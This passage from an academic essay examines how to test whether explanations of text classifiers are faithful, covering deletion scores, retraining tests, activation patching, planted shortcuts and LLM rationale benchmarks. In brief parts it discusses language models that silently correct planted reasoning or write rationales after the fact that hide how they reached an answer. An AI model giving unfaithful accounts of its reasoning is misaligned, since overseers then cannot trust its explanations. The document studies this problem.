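DeYoung and colleagues wanted rationales that "meaningfully influenced" the prediction, which is a causal requirement, and they said that how to measure this was an open question. Researchers still rely on the two scores. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes them as widely adopted, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to six large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a version that counts changed labels instead of measuring lost confidence.

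The small classifier f shows how the scores can go wrong. For "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it", with 0 as the placeholder, they are:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a ("wonderful") | 1 | 1 |
| b ("great") | 0 | 0 |
| c ("that is it") | 0 | 1 |
| a, b | 1 | 0 |
| a, c | 0 | 0 |
| b, c | 1 | 1 |

The program read a and c, but that pair has the worst possible comprehensiveness. Only the pair of adjectives gets perfect scores, even though the program read just one of them. As with predict-select-verify, this happens because masking c to 0 gives the program the opposite instruction instead of removing the instruction.

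Adding a third value meaning "no last sentence" would not solve the problem. The rule for f covers only two endings, so a programmer would have to decide what f does when the last sentence is missing, and the scores would depend on that decision. When f is a neural network, nobody deliberately decides what it does in that case.

### What exactly a deletion changes

Editing the input of a fixed program and rerunning it is certainly a manipulation. Whether it counts as an intervention in Woodward's sense depends on which variable the edit is meant to set.

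Replacing a word with a placeholder easily meets the requirements for an intervention if the variable is the word in a particular position and the placeholder is one of its possible values. The editor alone determines what goes in that position, and every other word stays the same. Deleting the word meets the requirements less cleanly, because it also shortens the text and moves every later word up one place. Only length affects the output of the classifier that labels any review of at least twelve words positive.

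But people who delete "wonderful" usually want to know the effect of the praise, not the effect of having that word there instead of a gap. If the variable is what the review says about the movie, the gap can also affect the output by a second route, because the classifier may respond to the oddness of the text. The deletion then violates the requirement that an intervention affect the output only through the variable it sets, as in the case of the inert drug.

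*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) raised this worry about images. When removing pixels lowers accuracy, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of what remains. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the features changed its prediction. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

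They still object to *off-distribution inputs*, which are unlike those the model trained on, because people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a network learns to judge the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just the placeholder, which never appeared in training, so the network's response to it depends largely on the network's design and random starting values. Every importance score subtracts that response from its response to the actual word, so the scores also depend on the design and starting values.

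Both points seem right. Woodward does not require the new input to look ordinary, so deleting words can be a proper intervention. The result is then a true answer to the question "why this output instead of the one for the text with those words deleted?", but few people who ask for an explanation have that question in mind.

### A wrapper that recognises gaps

Hsia and colleagues showed that testing a classifier on text with words deleted can give a very different answer from the one people want. They left a film-review classifier unchanged and put a second network in front of it to detect the type of input. With two labels, there are five types: an ordinary review, the rationale alone for either label, and a review without its rationale for either label. The combined system passes ordinary reviews to the original classifier. If the input is only a rationale, the system returns that rationale's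 label with full confidence. If the input is a review with the rationale removed, the system gives the corresponding label a confidence of zero.

The wrapper left the predictions and rationales on ordinary reviews unchanged, with an F1 score of 92.4 before and after. It raised the comprehensiveness of rationales based on attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. For randomly chosen words, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME achieved without the wrapper. The wrapper had less effect on sufficiency, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when given only a rationale.

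Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks. The rationales were no better than before, so a score that rises this much cannot be measuring their quality.

One could reply that the wrapped program does have different counterfactual behaviour. Its confidence drops sharply when the highlighted words are deleted, whereas the original classifier's mostly does not, and comprehensiveness correctly measures this difference. Two programs can agree on every review anyone will ever write and still differ on other inputs, and a causal account of a program should allow for that.

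This reply defends the calculation of the score but not its usual interpretation. The random words affect the wrapped program's output only because the program can detect that they are missing. If someone replaced "wonderful" with "dreadful" instead of leaving a gap, the detector would presumably treat the text as an ordinary review and pass it to the original classifier. Hsia and colleagues did not test such replacements, but a high score for deletion and a low one for ordinary substitutes would indicate that the program was responding to gaps rather than to the words themselves.

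Someone would have to build such a detector into a classifier deliberately. Ordinary networks may still respond mildly to gaps, so researchers have tried to make the altered inputs less strange.

### Better placeholders

The easiest fix is to choose a different placeholder. Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy the classifiers lost, assuming that stranger inputs cause larger losses. Accuracy fell least with a special mask token and with a setting that stops the network from attending to the word. Replacing the word's internal code with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more.

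A fifth method, which averages the classifier's predictions over words that a language model predicts are likely in the gap, was often more than 10 points worse than the best. Accuracy is a doubtful measure of strangeness in that case, because a likely word can change what the text says, and a classifier that then changes its label may be working correctly.

*When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) also uses "soft" versions of the two scores. These set to zero a random part of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. For sufficiency, more important words keep more of their embeddings. This avoids abrupt gaps, but an embedding with half its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word either.

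### Training on inputs with gaps

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the classifier on incomplete texts as well as full ones. They add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on full texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

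The faithfulness scores also changed, often for the worse. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the highest comprehensiveness found by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues think the earlier figures were too high because it is easier to push a model to extreme confidence with inputs unlike those it was trained on. They say it would be a mistake to prefer the ordinary models for seeming easier to explain.

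*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that predicts, within some tolerance, the effects of a stated family of interventions on a model that was trained on inputs altered in those ways. Naming the family is a clear improvement, because readers then know which contrast the explanation is about.

However, the training can change which features the model uses. For example, Janzing and colleagues' function ignores the second of two matching inputs. If such a model also trains on copies with the first input hidden, it will learn to use the second in those cases, because that still gives the right label. Hiding the first input then no longer changes the output, so the first input's comprehensiveness falls to zero. This may also explain some of the lower scores that Hase and colleagues found.

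This remedy also has to be applied before the classifier makes its decision, so it cannot help explain a decision that an ordinary classifier has already made.

### Retraining after the deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduces ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, and repeats the retraining five times at each level of deletion. Each new model is trained on inputs with deletions, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information.

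But the retrained models are not the one that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR therefore measures which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to a particular model. In the example with two matching inputs, deleting the first and retraining gives a model that reads the second and makes no mistakes. The first input would therefore appear unimportant, although the original function reads nothing else. ROAR's developers acknowledge that when features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

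A retrained model can also learn from the gaps that deletion leaves. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of missing pixels can act as an extra clue, which is the encoding problem again. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test have a persistent bias linked to how blurry an explanation is.

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) note another fault. ROAR deletes the highest-scoring features first, so it leaves those with strongly negative scores, which count against the predicted label. In a picture of a kite, some of the remaining pixels overlap the kite, so the new model can use them to identify it. With 90% of pixels removed from three sets of small images, three well-known attribution methods scored below random choice under ROAR.

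Their alternative keeps the top-ranked features, hides the rest, and retrains only the classifier's last layer. Most of the original model therefore stays unchanged, and the test runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. On the small images, it ranked Integrated Gradients first, as they expected from theory. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

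Agreement with theory is weak support for the new test, because testing was meant to show whether the theory holds for real networks. On a larger image model, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random. Cai and colleagues offer two plausible reasons why the method might fail there. Retraining one layer is a smaller change than retraining them all, but the result still applies to a classifier that learned to make decisions from partly hidden images.

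### Replacements that could occur in the data

Another approach is to avoid strange inputs rather than adapt the model to them. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, argue that an explanation should describe only input combinations that occur naturally. It would not help a rejected loan applicant to learn that they would have been approved with a negative number of late payments, which is impossible.

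They train a generative model, a network that produces new inputs resembling the data, to build each input from a few independent factors. Some factors, α, should affect the classifier's output Y, while others, β, account for the remaining variation. If g is the mapping from factors to inputs, training maximises

C(α, Y) + λ × D(p(g(α, β)), p(X)),

where C measures the influence of α on the output, D measures how closely the generated inputs resemble real ones, and λ sets the balance. Moving one factor and watching the picture change shows what the classifier responds to, such as a shape or a colour.

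C is the mutual information between α and Y, which ordinarily measures correlation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in their model it equals a measure of causal influence, because the factors are independent and come first in the causal order. They acknowledge that the causal interpretation depends on these modelling decisions.

The explanation also no longer concerns individual features. One factor may alter hundreds of pixels at once, and the experiment cannot show which of them the classifier responded to. If two inputs always agree in the data, a generative model that fits the data will always change them together, so using it can never show that the classifier ignores one of them.

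Filling a single gap with likely words has a similar drawback. If "wonderful" is removed from a glowing review, the most likely word after "the movie was" is another compliment, so the prediction stays positive and "wonderful" appears not to matter. Cai and colleagues object that generative replacements also prevent precise control over the change, which makes the test harder to interpret.

### Conditional and interventional averages

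Janzing and colleagues state the underlying choice exactly. Suppose an explanation keeps the features in a set T at their actual values x_T and averages over the others, X_rest. There are two ways to do this:

conditional: E[f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T]
interventional: E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

The conditional average takes the other features' values from examples that contain x_T, while the interventional average takes them from all the data.

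The difference affects *Shapley values*, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could be added. For example, suppose a function returns the first of two inputs that always match. When both equal 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the gap is 1/2. With conditional averages, each input gets 1/4, even though the function ignores the second. With interventional averages, the first gets 1/2 and the second gets 0.

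Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional average is correct. SHAP is the best-known software for Shapley values. Its designers had proposed the conditional average and used the interventional one to approximate it. Janzing and colleagues warn against "improving" SHAP by making that approximation more accurate.

The interventional average also has a drawback, because it requires running the function on the input (1, 0), which never occurs in the data. Any replacement that separates two features that always occur together produces an off-distribution input. This does no harm for a simple formula, but a neural network's response to such an input may be an accident of training. The interventional average is still the better choice for finding out what a program responds to, because the conditional average gives credit to unused features even when the program behaves sensibly on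 every input.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third treatment that uses knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. If higher income leads to higher savings, the method counts both income's direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through savings. This is better suited to advising Beckers's loan applicant than to explaining the bank's formula.

### The argument that attention allows no surgical intervention

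Grimsley and colleagues argue that some parts of a neural network cannot provide causal explanations at all, but their argument has a problem because it does not distinguish direct from indirect effects. They discuss *attention*, a mechanism that gives each word a weight and passes on a weighted average of the words' internal representations. Many researchers had highlighted the words with the largest weights as an explanation of the network's prediction.

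Two studies from 2019 cast doubt on this practice. Jain and Wallace found that they could scramble a network's attention weights, or search for very different ones, and often get the same output. Serrano and Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90% of the weights to zero without changing the output. Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention is not explanation, but for another reason. Their argument runs as follows:

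1. A causal explanation, on Woodward's account, requires surgical interventions.
2. An intervention is surgical only if all the other relevant variables stay fixed.
3. Attention is one part of a larger system of connected layers, and the experimenters held only some of its variables fixed.
4. So manipulating attention weights cannot support a causal explanation.

They illustrate the second step with three variables, where A affects C both directly and through B. They say that one must hold B fixed to explain how A affects C. In a second diagram, D affects H only through other variables. Holding all of those fixed would prevent D from changing H, so they conclude that no surgical intervention can explain the relationship.

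That conclusion should have cast doubt on the second step. By the same reasoning, pressing the igniter on a gas grill would not explain why the meat cooked, since pressing it cooks the meat only by lighting the flame. Woodward and Hitchcock's requirement that other causes stay unchanged does not apply to causes on the path from the variable intervened on to the outcome.

Holding B fixed is the right way to measure A's *direct* effect on C, but measuring the *total* effect requires letting B respond to A. Suppose B = 2A and C = A + B. When A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3. If we set A to 0 and let B change with it, C falls to 0, a total effect of 3. If we instead hold B at 2, C falls only to 2, a direct effect of 1.

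Researchers can run either experiment on a neural network. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) explains that overwriting a component's value measures its total effect on a later component, while overwriting only the value passed along one connection measures the direct effect. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls overwriting a single connection "more surgical".

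The layers before attention are not a problem either, because their values are already computed when an experimenter overwrites an attention weight, and they do not change. The later layers respond to the new weight, as they should. If the output stays the same, the experimenter has learned that this change to the weights had no causal effect on this prediction.

Grimsley and colleagues are still right to distrust highlights based on attention. By the time a network computes the weight for "wonderful", its representation of that word usually contains information from surrounding words. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this mixing is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations. An experiment can therefore change only the weight and still not reveal the effect of the word.

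In a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that part of the problem came from changing the attention weights while holding the rest of the trained network fixed. Doing this may put the network into a combination of states that it would never reach by itself. This objection is better than the one about surgery, and it applies generally to experiments on a network's internals.

### Interventions on internal activations

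In *activation patching*, an experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and records the internal values, or activations. She then runs the base input again, but replaces the activation at one point with the one from the source and lets the rest of the network continue. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) interprets the change in output as the effect of the information that differs between the two activations. This method doesn't require deleting any words, and the replacement activation comes from a real input.

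Copying an internal value from one run into another can distinguish programs that input-output tests cannot. The two-step version of the small classifier (output p OR q, with p = a AND c) and the version with the added step r = a AND b return the same output for every input. If the base is (1, 1, 1) and the source is the same review with "dreadful" in place of "wonderful", p is 0 in the source. Copying that value into the base run changes the two-step program's output to 0, because q is also 0 in the base run. The other program still returns 1, because r is 1.

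Atticus Geiger and others developed *causal abstraction*, a theory that turns such tests into a general method. A researcher writes down a simple causal model, such as the two-step program, and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable. She then makes the same swap, called an *interchange intervention*, in the model and the network and compares their outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines these swaps as operations on causal models, so they are interventions in the same formal sense as Pearl's. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures success by *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the simple model and the network give the same output.

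A network rarely stores a variable like p in one neuron, so Distributed Alignment Search, a method for finding such variables, learns new coordinates for the activations and swaps only some of them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) reports that work from 2023 made this approach practical for large language models. The search for coordinates needs limits. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear search can match any simple causal model to a network. A high score would then be weak evidence of how the network works.

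Grant and colleagues mainly study whether patched activations are off-distribution, and prove that they often must be. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and take the two edge points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the origin. They also found that three common methods produce off-distribution activations in practice.

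In their account, divergence is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later layers. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, because the output may then change as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. It can also change behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't test. Whether it is harmless depends on the claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output may still matter for claims about the layers in between.

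Grant and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty, when training the alignment method, for patched activations that diverge from natural ones. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. The network's own weights stayed frozen, so this fix, unlike training on texts with gaps, leaves the model being explained unchanged.

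## Testing rationales against known causes

A selector is easiest to test when the tester already knows what caused the prediction. Without that knowledge, people tend to compare highlights with the evidence they would have cited themselves, and *AttributionLab* (2023) explains why this is unreliable. A viewer who sees the dog highlighted in a photograph may conclude that the network used the dog when it used the grass. If the grass is highlighted instead, the viewer can't tell whether the network used the grass or the highlight is wrong.

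Researchers have therefore set up the cause in advance, either by planting it in the training data or by having people change only one thing in each text.

### Planted shortcuts

In an early attempt, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained image models so that some features should matter more to one model than to another. Some attribution methods were more likely than others to assign importance to unimportant features. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found a problem with this design. If both the background and an added object correlate with the label, a model can use the background alone, so a method that assigns the object no importance may be right.

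To ensure that a classifier relied on a known feature, researchers made every other feature useless for prediction. They used photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and then altered only the images labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. If each image keeps its original label with probability r, a model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 1/2. On 200 test images, guessing would reach 95% accuracy less than once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, so a network that reaches it must be using the watermark.

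Of 100 networks trained this way with various alterations, 70 passed that mark. None of the five attribution methods reliably found what those networks used. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its total score in altered regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods were often better at finding a watermark than at showing that its absence had led to a negative label. Rationales made of words selected from the text have the same difficulty because they can't include a missing word.

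Zhou and colleagues also gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier was right over 97% of the time but put only 8.6% of its attention weight on the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words. Select-then-predict models correctly selected mostly articles. But when the articles in one half of each review matched the label and those in the other half did not, some of these models selected articles from both halves.

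In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) combined a real task with a planted one. They copied texts from ordinary datasets, inserted made-up tokens that determined the label regardless of the rest of the text, and added these copies to the datasets, enlarging them by 20%. In the simplest version, each label had its own token. In another, two tokens appeared together and their order determined the label.

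They then checked that the models had learned the rule. The models were right on at least 99.7% of new texts containing the tokens, whereas models trained without the tokens were right on 50%. The experiment by Tan and colleagues lacked this check, because they added their misleading feature only after training. The table shows what share of each method's top two words were planted tokens, for film-review sentences with the two-token rule. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time.

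| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zeros | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from a placeholder token | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM. A method could also do well on an easy rule but poorly on a harder one. For the LSTM, gradient times input always found a single planted token, but its score on long film reviews fell to 0.35 when that token mattered only if another was present.

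The review's own sentiment agrees with the planted label about half the time, so it could act as a backup. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with tokens that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. Their models are now old, and they trained each one only once, but the differences between methods are too large to dismiss. A good score on planted tokens is evidence about little beyond similar models with similar shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues sensibly advise doing a "dry run" of the chosen method on a model that is certain to use a known feature before applying the method to the real model.

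### Texts rewritten by people

Made-up tokens are unlike anything a customer would write. To make more natural changes, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues paid people to edit restaurant reviews for *CEBaB* (2022). An editor might be asked to make only the food bad, changing "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" to "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The editors turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts by changing the descriptions of food, service, ambiance or noise. Five other people checked each text, and in 99% of cases a majority agreed that the edit had achieved its aim.

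The effect of an edit on a classifier N is then simply

effect = N(edited review) − N(original review).

An explanation method has to estimate how much an edit to a review changes the model's prediction, without seeing the edited review. Its error is the average distance between its estimates and the real effects. For a BERT model that predicted star ratings, changing a review's description of the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars on average. People's ratings of the same texts rose by 1.84.

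Most of the published methods did worse than a crude substitute, which estimates the effect of bad food by finding another customer's review that describes bad food but gives the same verdict on everything else, then taking the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. This result doesn't apply directly to highlights, because the methods estimated the effects of whole topics and the editors often changed many words at once. An edit can show that the praise for the food affected the prediction, but not whether the word "excellent" or the word "lobster" was responsible.

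A recent successor uses a known formula instead of edited texts. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, study a program that detects pain from facial movements called action units (AUs). A standard pain score combines them as

AU4 + max(AU6, AU7) + max(AU9, AU10) + AU43.

The researchers trained the program so that switching off a movement in the formula changes its prediction, but switching off any other movement does not. Agreement between the movements the program used and those in the formula rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while accuracy fell slightly. They acknowledge that this measures whether the program follows a structure they supplied, not whether an explanation method can discover one.

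The pain score formula takes the larger of AU6 and AU7, so when the two are equally strong, switching off just one leaves the score unchanged. This training would therefore penalize a program that followed the formula exactly.

### Language models that cite their own evidence

After classifying a text, a language model can select parts of the text as evidence for its label. Llama 3 did this when it selected one adjective but left out the sentence that made the adjective matter. A tester can change the selected evidence, or another part of the text, and see whether the label changes.

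Tapwal and colleagues vary the labels on summaries, which should not affect a judge's verdict. In most of their experiments, the judge compares two summaries paraphrased by the same language model, so neither should be better. The summaries carry no labels, labels attributing one to a language model and the other to an older program, the same labels swapped, or an uninformative badge. In a fifth condition, the judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels and then receives the corrected ones. Because the summaries stay the same, the experiments test whether the labels affect the verdict.

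The results are less clear than the design. The main measure is the share of verdicts that shifted towards the summary the label favoured, out of all those that shifted once labels were added. For five small open models with ordinary prompts, it was 1.00 with the original labels and close to 0 with the swapped ones. The measure leaves out how many verdicts changed, so a score of 1.00 could reflect only two changes in a hundred verdicts. A judge that trusted labels should also have followed the swapped ones, since the summaries were equally good.

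After seeing the corrected labels, these judges changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. Some verdicts may have changed only because the judges had to answer again, and no condition checks for this by repeating the question without a new label. If a label changes the verdict and the explanation never mentions the label, the explanation has omitted a cause. The test doesn't show whether the qualities the explanation mentions, such as completeness, affected the verdict.

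Han and colleagues planted flawed reasoning in a model's own output on the RFEval benchmark, which has separate checks for consistency and causal influence. An output is consistent if its reasoning and answer support the same conclusion, or if the later part openly identifies what was wrong with the earlier part. A model counts as faithful only if its output is consistent both with and without the planted reasoning, and the planted reasoning changes the conclusion of its later reasoning or its final answer.

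The 7,186 problems cover seven kinds of task. Models counted as faithful on 70% of legal questions but only 28% of mathematics problems and 24% of programming problems. Han and colleagues suggest that mathematics and programming lead models to correct a planted mistake, often without saying so. Silent correction is a real fault in an explanation. But a model that points out the mistake and returns to its original answer also fails, because the planted reasoning changed neither conclusion. This seems wrong, since the model's explanation discloses the correction.

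RFEval tests the causal effects of written reasoning, not of words in the input. It uses another model, OpenAI's o3, only to record which answer each output supports, and o3 agreed closely with human readers.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares one model's explanations with the word weights of other models. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews, news items and short encyclopedia-style descriptions, and explained each label. Patil separately trained simple classifiers that add up a weight for every word, and checked whether DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned the words with the largest weights. On news items, explanations of correct labels mentioned 53% of the top supporting words and 15% of the top contradicting ones. For wrong labels, the figures were 47% and 25%.

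Patil says that this measures agreement with an outside standard, not faithfulness to DeepSeek's own process. Even the agreement is hard to interpret because, as Patil describes the scoring, a word supports or contradicts the simple classifier's label, not DeepSeek's. Suppose DeepSeek wrongly labels a story "business", the simple classifier correctly labels it "sport", and DeepSeek cites "shares". That word counts as contradicting evidence even though it fits DeepSeek's label. The pattern could therefore arise just because the two models disagree more often when DeepSeek is wrong.

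One smaller check measured DeepSeek's own accuracy on the news items after words were removed. Accuracy was 84.8% after removing the top supporting words and 85.4% after removing random words, while removing the top contradicting words raised it to 87.7%. DeepSeek's labels evidently depend on some of these words, but the simple classifier chose which ones to remove, so the check doesn't test the evidence that DeepSeek cited.

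### Observational equivalence

Comparisons like Patil's use only texts, labels and explanations as they occurred. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Observation to Intervention* that such records cannot show that a rationale led to an answer. Different causal structures can be *observationally equivalent*, meaning they produce the same probabilities for everything an observer can record.

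Suppose a question X, a rationale R and an answer Y can each be 0 or 1, and all three always match. In one system, the question determines the rationale and the rationale determines the answer. In another, the question determines the answer and the system then writes a rationale to fit. Because the three values match in both systems, collecting more records will not distinguish them. An intervention that sets R to 0 when X is 1 will, because the first system then answers 0 and the second still answers 1.

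In general, the two structures factor the probabilities as

rationale first: P(X) × P(R | X) × P(Y | R)
answer first: P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(R | X, Y).

The answer-first formula can fit any records, because any joint probability can be split this way. The rationale-first formula fits only if the question adds no information about the answer once the rationale is known. Observation can therefore sometimes rule out the claim that the rationale alone produced the answer, but never the claim that the rationale came after the answer.

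With post-hoc selection, we know that the rationale was selected after the prediction, but the same records may still fit several classifiers that rely on different words, as they did for f and g.

#### The transfer test

Ye and colleagues wanted worked examples that would help a language model solve new problems. The usual practice is to let the model write its own solutions and keep those with correct answers. They add a further test:

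1. The model writes a rationale and a short program that carries out the same steps.
2. A search finds three other problems with the same logical structure.
3. A language model puts each new problem's numbers into the program without changing its steps.
4. A computer runs the program, and the rationale passes if all three answers are correct.

One problem is about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars a day. In a similar problem, a farm has 40 gallons of milk, of which the family drinks 5 and the calves 10, and the rest sells for $3 a gallon. The same steps give (40 − 5 − 10) × 3 = 75 dollars, which is correct, so the rationale passes this part of the test.

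The test is useful for choosing examples. With Llama 3, the share of mathematics problems that yielded a usable example fell from 86% to 52%, but accuracy on a set of reading questions rose from 75.0 to 80.9. With Qwen2.5, accuracy on the hardest mathematics problems rose from 58.1% to 65.3%. On ordinary school mathematics, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

It is seriously flawed as a test of faithfulness because it compares the program's answers with the correct answers, and the model never answers the new problems. A model could have memorized that the answer to the duck problem is 18 and then written out the proper subtraction. The rationale would pass the test even though the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

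Ye and colleagues accept that passing the test is not sufficient for faithfulness but maintain that it is necessary. That holds only if a faithful rationale must also describe a sound method. Suppose a model solves one problem with a bad method that happens to work there, and its rationale describes the method accurately. The rationale is faithful, but it fails the test as soon as the method gives a wrong answer to a similar problem. An accurate rationale for the classifier that labels any review of at least twelve words positive would also fail, because that rule mislabels many other reviews. A test of faithfulness has to compare the rationale's predictions with what the model does, whether or not the model is right.

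### A protocol for one rationale

The following procedure tests a single post-hoc rationale. The example uses the small classifier f, the review "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it", and the highlight "wonderful". The tester should choose the edits to the review before seeing any results, so she can't keep trying words until one gives the result she wants.

To test whether the selector influences the prediction, the tester first checks the five conditions for it to have no influence, then replaces it with a random selector and reruns the system. If the prediction stays the same, the tester can conclude that these highlights did not affect it, but not whether the highlighted words did. If the prediction changes, the selector is part of the decision, and the remaining steps must test the selector and classifier together.

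**Change the selected words.** Replace them with words that could naturally appear there, and have someone who doesn't know the prediction confirm that nothing else about the meaning has changed. The full set of edits for this review gives:

| Edit | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| "wonderful" becomes "dreadful" | 0 |
| "great" becomes "awful" | 1 |
| "That is it" becomes "Reverse the adjectives" | 1 |
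| "wonderful" and "great" both change | 0 |
| "great" and the ending both change | 0 |
| "wonderful" and the ending both change | 1 |

The second row justifies saying that f returned "positive" because the movie was "wonderful" rather than "dreadful". With a real classifier, the tester should also try a synonym such as "superb". If that changes the label too, the classifier may be responding to the particular word rather than to the praise. When a rationale contains several words, she should also change each one separately, or she could mistake a word with no effect for a cause. If nothing changes the label, the words may still have had an influence, because a backup cause could have produced the same label without them.

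A tester can also change the words that the rationale did not select. If changing one of them alters the label, the rationale has left out a difference-maker. It may still be correct about the words it includes, but it is incomplete. In this example, changing only "great" or only the ending leaves the label the same, so "wonderful" was the only difference-maker among the edits tried. But it was not enough for the prediction, because changing both of the others gives 0. If the label had stayed the same under every combination of changes to the unselected words, that would be evidence that "wonderful" was sufficient within the range of texts tested.

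Zhou and colleagues note that changing one word at a time misses backups, so a tester should change words in pairs. If changing two words together changes the label but changing either one alone does not, the tester can conclude that the prediction depended on them jointly, but not that the program read both. In the table, "great" and the ending form such a pair, although f never read "great".

In the last row, where the ending is changed, replacing "wonderful" no longer makes the output negative, so "wonderful" mattered only because of how the review ended. A 200-word review has 19,900 pairs of words, so a tester has to work with phrases or a short list of candidates. If she finds no backups, that result applies only to the pairs she tried.

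This step compares the rationale with random selections of words, and it needs a longer text because f has only three features. Suppose a rationale contains five words, and replacing them changes the label in nine rewrites out of ten. The tester draws 99 random sets of five words, matched by part of speech, and rewrites them in the same way. If only four of those sets change the label at least as often, the rationale is among the best five of the 100 sets. A random choice would rank that high about 5% of the time, so this is fair evidence that the selection on this text was better than chance. If sixty sets do as well, the label is easy to change and the rationale has not picked out unusually influential words, although the earlier finding that these words made a difference still holds.

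A selector can pass all of these tests on one review by luck. The one that always highlights the last favourable adjective would pass them here. To judge a selector in general, the tester has to repeat the tests on other reviews, including some where a different word should matter, such as the same review with the ending "Reverse the adjectives".
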